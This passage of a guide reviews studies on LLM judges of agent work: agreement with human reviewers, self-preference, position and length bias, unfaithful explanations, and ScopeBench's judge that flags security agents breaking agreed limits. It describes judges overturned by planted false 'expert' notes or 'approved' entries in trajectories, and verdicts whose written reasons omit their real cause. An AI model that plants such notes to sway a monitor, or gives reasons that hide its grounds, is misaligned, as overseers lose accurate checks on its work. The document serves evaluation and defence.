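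That result applies only to this judge. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and kept the rubric, tasks and agent's work the same, the share of tasks on which Opus 4.8 was judged to meet every completion criterion fell from 52% to 30%. People put it at 54%. Both judges ranked the three agents in the same order, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that their rubrics are robust. The ranking is good enough for choosing the best agent, but a company that wants to know what share of its reports are good would get very different answers from the two judges.

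Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Universe*, used a judge to select training examples for computer-use agents. GPT-5.4 scored trajectories from 0 to 1, based on the actions, any command output and up to 15 screenshots, and accepted those scoring at least 0.75. For each of 16 applications, three people who couldn't see the scores reviewed 30 accepted and 30 rejected trajectories. After weighting the results by how often the judge accepted work in each application, Shi and colleagues found 97.0% agreement between the judge and the reviewers, with a kappa of 0.94.

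| People's label | Accepted by the judge | Rejected by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | 475 | 25 |
| Partial success | 5 | 406 |
| Failure | 0 | 49 |

The 97% figure comes from counting partial successes as failures. If they counted as passes, the judge would have wrongly rejected 431 of the 480 trajectories in the right-hand column, and the weighted agreement would be only about 58%. Shi and colleagues chose the 0.75 threshold to keep unfinished work out of their training data, so this isn't a flaw in the judge. A company that was happy with partly finished work would need a lower threshold and would have to test the judge against people again.

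Neither study reports how often two people would have agreed on these verdicts. Li and colleagues also don't mention whether the human reviewer was blind to the judge's decisions, which can make a large difference to the measured agreement.

### Why the studies differ so much

In SkillForgeBench, two experts split the requirements into small, separate checks for the judge and gave each an explicit condition for passing, whereas Im's judge had to give one verdict on a whole conversation. A question such as "Does the file list every reference?" leaves both people and judges less room for disagreement than "Did the agent serve the customer properly?"

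The judges also saw different evidence. The SkillForgeBench judge could open the finished files, and the CUA-Universe judge could read command output that confirmed an edit. Im's main judge saw only the first 600 characters of each tool result and had no policy to compare the results with.

A shortened record can also make a model too strict. In some of Im's runs, another LLM had to approve each database change in advance, and it received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one case, the status of a customer's order appeared at character 950. The LLM rejected a valid change to the order five times because it couldn't find the status, and the customer never got the change. A company should check what text reaches its judge before blaming the model.

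The share of hard cases probably also affects how often the judge agrees with people. Many tau2-bench tasks require the agent to refuse what the customer wants, so an agent that complies can look helpful and still be wrong. In CUA-Universe, most of the rejected trajectories were only partly finished. Unfinished work may be easier to recognise than work that looks complete but should not have been done.

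The choice of sample can also raise or lower the result. If the company labelled only the reports on which its judge and a program check disagreed, the judge would look worse than it is on ordinary reports. Im used weighting to correct for the choice of sample, as did Shi and colleagues. Li and colleagues compared the judge with people only on the work of the strongest agent they tested, so the comparison doesn't show how well the judge would recognise a weaker agent's mistakes.

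The judge models differed too, and GPT-4.1 mini is much weaker than GPT-5.5. No study varied these factors one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The Universal Verifier's kappas of 0.58 and 0.64 fall between the extremes. The company's own judge may not match the 96% that somebody else's reached.

### Choosing between single-agent and multi-agent answers

Judges may also have to compare whole systems. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Cheon, 2026) compared how well a team of agents and a single agent answer complicated health questions. A user might ask whether their blood pressure has risen over the years, whether they should worry, and what they should change. The multi-agent version split the question among specialist agents and merged their answers, while the single-agent version used only one of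 those specialists.

Two evaluators compared the answers to 120 questions in Korean without knowing which system had written which. They chose the multi-agent answer 66.7% and 68.3% of the time. They agreed with each other on 110 questions (91.7%), with a kappa of 0.81. Four LLM judges scored the same answers, and Kim and colleagues counted the answer with the higher score as the judge's choice:

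| Evaluator | Agreement with the two people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The other person | 91.7% | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.0% and 90.0% | 0.78 and 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.2% and 89.2% | 0.64 and 0.75 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 80.0% and 78.3% | 0.56 and 0.51 |
| Solar Pro 4 | 73.1% and 75.0% | 0.36 and 0.40 |

Every judge agreed with the people less than the people agreed with each other, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close. Always choosing the multi-agent answer, without reading the answers, would have matched the people 66.7% and 68.3% of the time. Solar Pro 4 did only about seven percentage points better.

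All four judges still gave the multi-agent system the higher average score, in line with people's choices. They also preferred its answers about as often as people did, between 65% and 72% of the time. Their mistakes on individual questions went in both directions and largely cancelled out. In the company's invented table, by contrast, most mistakes were false passes, so the judge got the overall pass rate wrong despite its 80% agreement. A judge can therefore be good enough to compare two systems but too unreliable to decide whether a particular user should see a particular answer.

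The judges had the most trouble with close cases. GPT-6 Sol gave both answers the same score on 17 questions. When Kim and colleagues made it pick one, it agreed with people on 59% to 65% of those questions, compared with about 82% of the rest. A study that left out ties would have reported higher agreement for this judge.

The human evaluators' choices also have limits. Both evaluators worked for the company that built the system, and neither had medical training, so their preferences don't show that the advice was medically sound. The multi-agent answers were also 34% longer on average. On the 22 questions where the two answers had similar lengths, one evaluator chose the multi-agent answer 59% of the time and the other 50%. The people and the judges may have agreed partly because they both liked longer answers, though 22 questions are too few to settle this.

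### Can the judge replace an annotator?

How much agreement is good enough depends on the task. If two experts agree on 75% of reports, it makes little sense to require a judge to agree with each of them on 95%. It is fairer to compare how often the judge agrees with an expert to how often another person does.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. It leaves out one human annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the judge each match the remaining annotators. If the judge does about as well as the people it would replace, the team has a reason to use it instead. In tests on ten datasets, language models could replace people for some tasks but not for others.

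That test needs the same annotators to label every item, which is often impractical. The company, for example, may have to divide its 200 reports among several pairs of reviewers. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It works roughly as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the labelled items, with some items appearing more than once.
2. For each item, draw a fixed number of human labels and calculate how well these labels agree across the sample.
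3. Replace one human label per item with the judge's label and calculate the agreement again.
4. Repeat this many times to see how much the difference varies by chance.
5. Accept the judge only if the mixed group's agreement is not worse than the all-human group's by more than a margin chosen in advance.

About 100 items are often enough. In experiments with real data, language models passed in about half of the cases, and the result depended mainly on the task.

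Kim and colleagues didn't run either test, but their results give a rough idea of the comparison. The two people agreed on 91.7% of the questions. Replacing either person with Claude Opus 5.5 would lower agreement to 90.0%, and replacing one with Solar Pro 4 would lower it to about 74%. Solar Pro 4 is clearly a poor replacement. Claude Opus 5.5 looks like a good one, but with only 120 questions, its true agreement could be as low as 83%, so the company would have to decide beforehand how large a drop it could accept.

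A judge can pass such a test and still be inaccurate. If the annotators often disagree with each other, the standard is low. A judge can also agree with people as often as people agree with each other while making nearly all its mistakes in one direction, so the company still needs to look at the judge's false passes and false fails separately.

The company also needs to compare the judge with simple rules, because a rule can sometimes agree with people almost as often as they agree with each other. After relabelling, each of Im's annotators considered at least 69% of the conversations compliant with the policy. A rule that always answered "compliant" would therefore have matched each of them at least 69% of the time, about five percentage points less than they matched each other. A replacement test based on raw agreement might accept that rule if the margin were generous, although its kappa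 and J would both be zero.

For the market reports, the company could also test simple rules whose answers vary, such as passing any report with more than 20 citations or preferring the longer of two reports. If counting citations matches the reviewers' verdicts nearly as well as the judge does, the company has little evidence that paying for the judge to read the sources improves its verdicts.

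## Testing whether the judge favours its own model family

The company's writer agent may run on a model from the same family as its judge. If the judge prefers the team's reports to those of a rival system, the reason may be self-preference or that the reports are better. The same doubt arose in GDPval, where OpenAI's grader agreed less with experts about the work of OpenAI's stronger models.

One way to separate bias from merit is to keep the work fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this with eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Every model answered 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Every model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. The researchers calculated

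rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

where rank 1 is the best. If the other judges put an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it puts it second, the bias is 2 places. On average, models placed their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, and all eight favoured themselves. Four of them show why the comparison with other judges is necessary:

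| Judge | How often it ranked its own answer above a competitor's | Rank bias in places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.32 |

The middle column doesn't account for answer quality, so on its own it makes Opus 5 look extremely biased and Qwen look modest. The other judges also thought Opus 5 wrote the best answers, ranking them about second on average. Qwen wrote the weakest answers and still ranked them slightly higher than the other judges did.

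An answer in second place can rise by only one place, so Opus 5's bias of 0.97 in the last column is close to the largest it could have shown. That figure doesn't prove that Opus 5 is less biased than the GPT models. The study also has no human verdicts yet, because the physicians haven't finished their review. If a model correctly sees a strength in its own answer that the other seven miss, the formula counts this as bias.

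The same confusion arises when judges pick the better of two answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four older families of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) judge their own and each other's answers. With ties counting as half a win, the Qwen judge gave Qwen 62.0% of its comparisons, while the Yi judge gave Yi only 49.7%. The other three judges gave Qwen 54.4% and Yi 42.1%, so both of these judges favoured their own family by 7.6 percentage points. Across the four families, the advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. The advantage did not shrink when the researchers accounted for which answer two human annotators had preferred.

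### How often a judge passes its own failures

For pass/fail work, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use a ratio:

self-preference ratio = share of its own bad work that the judge passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' bad work that it passes

Suppose a judge passes 12 of the 40 bad reports that its own model wrote (30%), and an average of 20% of those written by unrelated models. Its ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.20 = 1.5. If it passed 30% of every model's bad reports, it would be lenient, but its ratio would be 1.

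Pombal and colleagues used 12 models as both writers and judges. They began with criteria that a program can check, so that nobody could dispute the right verdict. One benchmark, IFEval, has instructions such as "no commas". In the other, LiveCodeBench, models write code and the judge has to decide whether it would pass each of 5,685 tests. These are some of the results for code:

| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
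|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |

GPT-5 has by far the highest ratio, yet 97% of its verdicts were correct, more than for any other judge. Its ratio is based on few errors. GPT-5's own code failed only 337 tests, and as a judge it wrongly passed 128 of them. Those 128 errors are about 0.2% of its roughly 68,000 verdicts, and they would raise its own benchmark score by at most 2.3 percentage points. The ratio is so large mainly because GPT-5 passed only 1.9% of other models' bad code, and that rate is the denominator.

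Llama 4 Maverick is a much worse judge, but it looks better on this measure. A very lenient judge can't have a high ratio. For example, one that passes 92% of unrelated bad work, about the rate of Im's main judge, can reach at most 1.09. The company should therefore look at the two percentages as well as the ratio.

A strong model's mistakes may also be harder for any judge to spot. To reduce this problem, Pombal and colleagues compared how GPT-5 judged its own code and Claude Sonnet 4.5's on 209 tests that both models' code had failed. GPT-5 passed its own code about 5.5 times as often as Sonnet's, with a plausible range of 3 to 13. This is a fairer estimate than the earlier figure of 20, although the two models may have failed the same test for different reasons.

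The results for IFEval are weaker. Eleven of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but most of the differences could be due to chance. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on only 7 wrong passes. Objective criteria don't guarantee a fair judge, but the company can avoid the problem by checking such criteria with a program.

Self-preference on IFEval was considerably higher when judges chose between two answers than when they assessed each criterion separately or gave a single score. This makes sense if a judge can identify its own answer more easily beside a competitor's. But Pombal and colleagues left GPT-5 and the Claude models out of that comparison to save money, so the result may not hold for stronger judges.

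They also tested criteria that require judgement, using HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations. The reference was a majority vote of five LLM judges, so "too high" here means higher than the other models would score, and physicians might disagree with all of them. After adjusting for each judge's general strictness, they found that Gemma 3 4B scored itself almost 11 points too high out of 100. The paper's headline figure of "up to 10 points" comes from this small model. GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high, which could still decide a comparison between two good models. The Llama judges were stricter with their own family than with others.

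### Self-preference when judges score agents

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, studied customer-service agents on tau2-bench, the benchmark with an answer key that Im used. They tested 25 versions of agents from six providers and had several LLM judges score the conversations from 1 to 7. GPT-5.5 was about 0.8 points stricter than Claude Opus 4.8 overall, so comparing the two judges' scores for Claude agents would have confused strictness with bias. The researchers instead used a difference of differences:

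(Opus's score − GPT's score for Claude agents) − (Opus's score − GPT's score for other agents) = 0.75 points

Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that Opus 4.8 inflates the scores of Claude agents. But the calculation would give the same result if Opus 4.8 were fair and GPT-5.5 marked Claude agents down. Their rankings make this second explanation plausible:

| Agent | Rank by tasks completed | Rank by Opus 4.8 | Rank by GPT-5.5 |
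|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, higher temperature | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Opus 4.8, the Claude judge, ranked the best Claude agents too low, and GPT-5.5 ranked them even lower. The top agents' success rates were close, so their exact order is uncertain, but the table gives little evidence that the Claude judge favoured its own family.

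The judges ranked the 25 agents in much the same order as a ranking by tasks completed, with a correlation of 0.94 for Opus 4.8 and 0.84 for GPT-5.5. But when two agents' success rates were less than 10 percentage points apart, Opus 4.8 preferred the worse agent 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for larger gaps. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had similar trouble with close pairs, so self-preference isn't the main reason. Still, a company choosing between two versions of its own team will usually be comparing systems that are almost equally good, and a bonus of 0.75 points could easily decide the result.

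Other results show no strong pattern of judges favouring their own family. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models respond to prompts that involve a risk to children. A panel of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the responses. GPT-5.4 had the highest failure rate, 58.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on more than 30% of the prompts, even though both were on the panel. However, Claude Fable 5 had the lowest failure rate, 2.3%, and Claude Opus 4.6's grades carried 70% of the weight, so these figures can't rule out self-preference.

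*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to score agents that handled customer complaints, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5 itself. This result doesn't rule out bias towards GPT-5, because DeepSeek may have deserved a larger lead.

The results may differ from the medical study's because the judges had to answer a different kind of question. CAREBench's judges only had to decide whether a response made harm to a child easier, and they saw four similar responses that people had already labelled. Ansari and colleagues' judges had to rank eight answers by their overall clinical judgement, which depends more on taste. But taste can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 favoured its own code on tests with a definite right answer. The company can't assume that its own judge will be as biased, or as unbiased, as the judges in another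 study.

### Self-recognition, familiar wording and shared mistakes

A judge might recognise its own work and reward it. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges to guess whether each output was their own. On code, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for outputs the judges recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. However, the recognised outputs may just be very typical of how the judge writes. Knowing who wrote an answer also does not seem to be enough to increase the bias. When Ansari and colleagues showed their judges the models' names, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places.

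Familiar wording could therefore be the cause. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), so researchers can measure how predictable a text is to the model. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned each token about twice the probability, on average, when the text came from their own family. Adjusting for this reduced the measured family effect by 61%. Pombal and colleagues found less support for this explanation. Among the quarter of outputs that were most predictable to the judges, the ratio for code was still 1.48. Neither team rewrote answers to change only their familiarity, so the correlation might have another cause. For example, a model may write in a certain way and also rate that way of writing highly for its quality rather than its familiarity.

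Shared mistakes are the third possibility. A model that misreads a programming problem when writing the code may misread it in the same way when judging. Pombal and colleagues found that when every model's code had failed a test, judges from different families wrongly passed the same pieces of code more often than chance would explain. This is indirect evidence, because it shows mistakes shared between families but doesn't test whether a model repeats its own. If factual mistakes were the main cause, self-preference should be strongest on criteria about accuracy, but on HealthBench it was about as strong for completeness and communication quality.

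### Panels and other remedies

The most common remedy is to use several judges from different families. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges, including GPT-5. The panel passed GPT-5's bad code about 4 times as often as unrelated models' bad code, compared with 20 times when GPT-5 judged alone. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's code, the ratio fell from 1.8 to 1.3. Some of the remaining gap for GPT-5 is probably because its mistakes are hard for any judge to spot.

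Averaging the judges' scores reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If one of three judges gives its own family an extra 0.75 points, an equal average still raises the final score by 0.25. CAREBench weights its judges to match human labels, and with those weights a 0.75-point bonus from the Claude judge would add about 0.53. The weighted panel agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with each other (kappa of 0.55 and 0.52, respectively), so the weights may well be right for that task, but they make the panel depend heavily on one model family.

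A panel is also less useful when its members make the same mistakes. In GAUGE, averaging four judges left the error rate on closely matched agents unchanged at 31%. Leaving pairs unranked when their scores were too close roughly halved the error rate on the remaining pairs.

It isn't clear which judges make the best panel. Pombal and colleagues conclude that choosing accurate judges reduces self-preference more than mixing model families does. But they averaged the members' individual self-preference ratios instead of measuring the panel's votes, and the more accurate panels had higher averages. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of pairwise outcomes changed when the panel was no longer balanced between families. At the least, the family that wrote the work shouldn't also dominate the panel.

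Some obvious remedies do little. Hiding the models' names is easy and sensible, but the medical study found a large bias even when the names were hidden. Asking the judge to reason for longer didn't reduce the bias on IFEval either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave correct verdicts 92% of the time instead of 84%, but its self-preference ratio rose from about 1.0 to 1.6. Pombal and colleagues did reduce self-preference on IFEval by dropping criteria on which the judges often disagreed. The company shouldn't drop an important criterion because judges disagree on it, but it could ask people to check that criterion instead.

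### Position and length bias

A judge that compares two reports may prefer whichever it reads first. Awuni and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, and the judges changed their choice in 55.4% of cases. Gemma changed its choice in 78.8%. Choosing at random would produce a change in only 50% of cases, so Gemma was mostly following the order. The standard remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. This doubles the cost and can hide real preferences, including self-preference. For longer lists, Ansari and colleagues gave each judge the answers in a random order.

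Judges also tend to prefer long answers. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after the researchers adjusted for the model that wrote it. Some of the extra text may have been useful, so the company shouldn't simply penalise length. It can give competing systems the same length limit, compare reports of similar length, or check whether its human reviewers prefer the longer reports as strongly as the judge does.

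### When several models share the work

When a team uses several models, the judge may share a family with only some of the agents, so the output is only partly its own. Suppose a Gemini model plans the market report, a GPT model reads the filings and a Claude model writes the text. A Claude judge would find the wording familiar. A GPT judge might find it less familiar but misread a table in the same way as the GPT model that read the filings, and so pass a false sales figure. These possible causes of self-preference involve different agents, so the company can't assume that only the writer's family matters.

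Even a judge from a model family outside the team, which seems the safest choice, may not be fully independent. Pombal and colleagues point out that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers train them on similar data or on other models' outputs.

These studies lack the evidence on mixed teams that the company needs most, because they all measured self-preference on work that a single model had produced, apart from the simulated people some agents talked to. Ansari and colleagues also tested medical consultations in which a Mistral model played the patient. Judges ranked their own model's consultations 0.53 to 0.62 places higher than other judges did, about half the bias they showed for written answers. The bias may have been smaller because another model had written part of the text, but a consultation is also a different task, and the judges were told to score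 only the doctor. The company can't infer from this result how a judge would treat a report with facts from one model and sentences from another.

The company could find out by swapping one agent at a time. It could give the same research notes to a Claude writer and a GPT writer, then compare how judges from both families score the two reports. Next, it could keep the same writer and swap the researcher. If only the first swap changes the gap between the judges' scores, the wording is probably responsible for the gap.

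### A test the company can run

The company needs two versions of its team that differ in model family, A and B, and a judge from each family. Both versions should answer the same client questions, and people should label the reports without knowing which version wrote them. A third judge from an unrelated family, C, is also useful. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Reports | People pass | Judge A passes | Judge B passes | Judge C passes |
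|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from version A | 60 | 72 | 64 | 63 |
| 100 from version B | 50 | 54 | 58 | 51 |

Judge A passes 12 reports too many from its own family and 4 too many from the other, so it favours its own by 8 points. Judge B passes 8 too many from its own family and 4 too many from the other, a difference of 4 points. The difference of differences adds the two together:

(72 − 64) − (54 − 58) = 12 points

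The human labels cancel out of this formula, so the 12 points measure only the two judges' combined self-preference. Measuring each judge's share requires a comparison with human labels. GAUGE's 0.75 points therefore can't show whether the self-preference came from the Claude judge or the GPT judge.

Judge C, which belongs to neither version's model family, helps correct the estimates for judges A and B. It passes 3 reports too many from version A and 1 too many from version B, so version A's reports may contain mistakes that are harder for any judge to notice. That would account for about 2 points. Subtracting them from judge A's 8 points and adding them to judge B's 4 gives each judge a self-preference of about 6 points.

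With 100 reports per version, these figures are very uncertain. If the two judges disagree on a fifth of the reports, the 12 points could plausibly be anything from 0 to 24. About 1,000 reports per version would narrow the margin of error to 4 points either way. The extra reports wouldn't need human labels, because those cancel out. At ten cents a verdict, two judges could score all 2,000 reports for $400, plus the cost of producing them.

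Judges that give scores instead of pass/fail verdicts may use the scale differently. Before comparing judges, Ng and colleagues therefore subtract each judge's average score from its scores and divide by the standard deviation of those scores.

The human reviewers also have to judge whether the agent did the task correctly, rather than whether they liked the result. In GAUGE, three annotators rated how satisfying 150 of the conversations were. Of the 40 they found satisfying, the agent had failed the customer's task in 23 (57.5%), almost the same failure rate as in the whole sample. If the company asked its reviewers whether they liked a report, a judge that correctly rejected a pleasant report with false figures would seem biased against the model that wrote it.

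## Checking the judge's stated reasons

The company's judge writes an explanation with every verdict, and reviewers would like to use the explanations to decide which verdicts to trust. They face three kinds of opacity:

- **The model's inner workings.** A verdict comes out of billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can simply read off from them why one report failed.
- **The written reasons.** The model generates its explanation as text, which may leave out whatever actually changed the verdict.
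- **The provider.** A company that sells access to a closed model may not disclose its version, settings or training data.

In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran into the third problem when they compared five models' interpretations of interviews. They found no published default settings for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they used the defaults of Meta's Llama models. Anyone who uses a closed model as a judge has the same difficulty, and the provider may also change the model without notice.

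Running an open-weight model lets the company control the version and settings, but the model's inner workings are just as hard to interpret and its stated reasons may be just as unreliable. The written reasons are the easiest of the three to test.

### Changing a label and keeping the work

The usual test has three steps:

1. Show the judge two pieces of work, each with an irrelevant label, such as a claimed author.
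2. Swap the labels, keep everything else identical, and ask again.
3. Check whether the verdict changed and whether the explanation mentions the label.

If the verdict changes and the explanation doesn't mention the label, the explanation has left out part of the cause.

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. In one version, the prompt dated one answer to 2025 and the other to 1950. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it had the newer date and 42% when it had the older one, so swapping the dates changed at least 30 of the 100 verdicts. For Gemini, the difference was 16 points. Attributing an answer to an expert rather than an unknown source changed how often GPT-4o chose it by 18 points. None of the explanations mentioned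 a label; they cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

A date can be relevant to a factual answer because newer information may be better, but if the judge used the date for that reason, its explanation should have mentioned it. The date of a market report clearly matters, so the company should test its judge with a label other than the date.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and six kinds of label. On average, swapping the labels moved the judges' choices by about 18 percentage points for factual answers and 23 for stories. The explanations mentioned the labels about 10% and 2% of the time. An explanation needs to mention a label only if the label made a difference, so nobody should expect 100%, but these rates are too low to account for the shifts. Individual results varied a lot:

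| Judge | Label | Work | Shift in choices | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | Factual answers | 30 points | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's education | Stories | 74 points | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Factual answers | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's ethnicity | Factual answers | 3 points | 46% |

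Qwen3's explanations often mentioned the date, which still influenced its choices. Almost half of them also mentioned the author's ethnicity, although that label hardly affected its choices. Whether an explanation mentions a label therefore doesn't prove whether the label mattered. Some labels seem harmless, such as the author's gender, which moved no judge's choices by more than six points. All six judges are now old, so the company would have to run the test on its own judge.

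Other uses of language models have the same problem. *RFEval* (2026) tested twelve open reasoning models on 7,186 problems, checking whether each model's written reasoning fit its answer and whether changing the reasoning changed the answer. The models failed this test in 49.7% of outputs, and their accuracy did not reliably predict whether they would pass. A judge that agrees well with people may still give reasons that had little to do with its verdicts.

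### Collecting the evidence before the verdict

A judge that must first commit to its evidence is less able to invent reasons afterwards. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple tested this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) with five small open models. Each judge compared two paraphrases of the same summary, with false labels marking one as written by a language model. When the researchers revealed the true labels, the judges changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time.

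In the alternative procedure, the judge first wrote notes with supporting quotations, without giving a verdict. It then scored the summaries using only those notes, which it could no longer edit. With this procedure, only 5% to 22% of verdicts changed. Simply telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made almost no difference.

Some of the improvement probably came from ties. When the judges saw no labels, the new procedure led them to call 82% to 94% of the pairs equal. That was the right answer for two paraphrases, but it doesn't show that the judges would recognise a better summary when there was one.

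### When an agentic judge sees somebody else's verdict

An agentic judge can gather good evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four such judges about 980 pieces of agent work, along with tools to inspect files, query databases or search the web. The judges assessed each piece three times without a note and three times with a false note claiming that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's own. With the majority of each three assessments taken as the judge's verdict, the note overturned 38% of Claude Opus 4.7's correct verdicts and 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

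In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge found all 200, wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, and then failed the work because it deferred to the expert. Anyone who read that explanation would notice that the verdict contradicted the judge's own evidence.

In other explanations, the note's influence is harder to detect. One agent had to identify instruments in a museum and called an erhu, a Chinese fiddle, a "huqin". Without the note, the judge accepted the answer in most runs because the erhu belongs to the huqin family. With the note, it cited the same fact but called the answer incorrect. Both explanations rest on real evidence, and a reader who saw only the second would have no reason to suspect that the note had influenced the judge.

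This limits what the company can gain by requiring evidence. When Brown and colleagues made Sonnet 4.6 cite an observation for every requirement, the share of its correct verdicts that the note overturned fell only from 18% to 16%. Telling the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced that share to 5%, but also made the judge ignore correct notes more often. The share of its wrong verdicts that a note corrected fell from 30% to 12%.

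Teams of agents often produce such notes. For example, a reviewer agent may write "approved" in the trajectory that the judge later reads. In Brown and colleagues' tests, a note in the middle of the trajectory had about half the effect of one in the judge's instructions. The company could remove the approvals before the judge reads the trajectory, or at least test whether they change its verdicts.

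### Convincing reasons for wrong verdicts

Label tests reveal only the influences that somebody thought to test. Reading the explanations for signs of error doesn't help much either, because a wrong verdict usually comes with reasons that support it. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), people read explanations of judges' wrong verdicts and tried to work out which verdict each explanation supported. They inferred the wrong verdict from 87% of the explanations and the correct one from 2%.

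Judges can also make the right choice for reasons people wouldn't give. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares judges' reasons with the key reasons people gave for the same choices. Even the most advanced models scored only about 0.4 out of 1, and some judges with similar accuracy had clearly different scores. But a reason people didn't mention may still be valid, so a low score doesn't prove that the judge's reasoning was bad.

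### Verdicts that a person can check

If the company can check the judge's claim, it doesn't need to know what caused the verdict. For example, if the judge writes that page 4 gives the wrong sales figure, someone can compare that figure with the one in the filing.

Checking a judge's explanation works only if the explanation is specific. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) accepts a reason only if it names a substantive flaw or strength. "Answer A is more complete" doesn't count, and neither does praise for the formatting. For an agent's work, the explanation should also identify where the flaw is.

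Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows what can go wrong when a judge doesn't have to point to anything. He took correct runs of a simulated support desk and planted one fault in each. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply nevertheless flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It can't have detected the faults, because it saw exactly the same text as for the correct runs, and it flagged those just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting

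paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

which is zero for this judge. When he told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of these four types and none of the 100 correct runs. Real work will be harder than a scripted support desk, but the company can calculate the same difference for any errors it plants in good reports.

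It could also require the judge to return its evidence in a form like this, here with invented details:

```json
{
  "criterion": "Every explanation of a trend follows from its source",
  "verdict": "fail",
  "report_location": "page 4, paragraph 2",
  "source_location": "source 12, page 3",
  "source_quote": "Prices fell after two suppliers cut their margins.",
  "reason": "The report attributes the fall to cheaper components."
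}
```

If a judge fails a report and quotes the source as its reason, a program can confirm that the quotation appears in the source, and a person can decide whether it contradicts the report. A pass is harder to check because no single passage can show that a report has no mistakes. The judge could list the source passage behind each claim, much as the Universal Verifier matches screenshots to criteria. A reviewer could then read a few of those passages.

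### ScopeBench's calibration

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a judge's evidence is sound. It studied agents that look for security flaws in a client's systems and must stay within agreed limits. In one task, the agent may try to read a restricted helpdesk ticket but may not change who owns it. When the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, reports a violation, it must give the number of the tool call, the rule the call broke and a short reason.

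Five annotators had independently marked the forbidden calls in 100 trajectories. A trajectory counted as a violation if at least three of them had marked a call in it.

| Annotators' verdict | Trajectories | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Violation, unanimous | 57 | 57 |
| Violation, by majority | 17 | 17 |
| No violation, by majority | 15 | 7 |
| No violation, unanimous | 11 | 10 |

The judge matched the annotators on 67 of the 68 unanimous trajectories. It flagged 9 of the 26 trajectories that the majority had cleared, a false-fail rate of 35%, but one or two annotators had also seen a violation in 8 of those 9.

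The judge's citations were also good. In 70 of the 74 trajectories with a violation, the judge cited at least one call that three or more annotators had marked. This measure is fairly generous, because the judge could cite several calls and needed only one match.

The researchers could see these trajectories while developing the judge, so the results may be too favourable. They therefore had an expert label 100 new trajectories without seeing the judge's verdicts. The expert confirmed 36 of the 50 violations the judge had reported (72%) and found none in the 50 trajectories the judge had cleared. Because the expert checked only 50 cleared trajectories, the true share of cleared trajectories that contain a violation could be as high as about 7%.

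The judge also had a detailed list of what was forbidden in each task. The company can write such a list for criteria like "every figure needs a source", but would struggle to write one for "the report covers regulation in enough detail".

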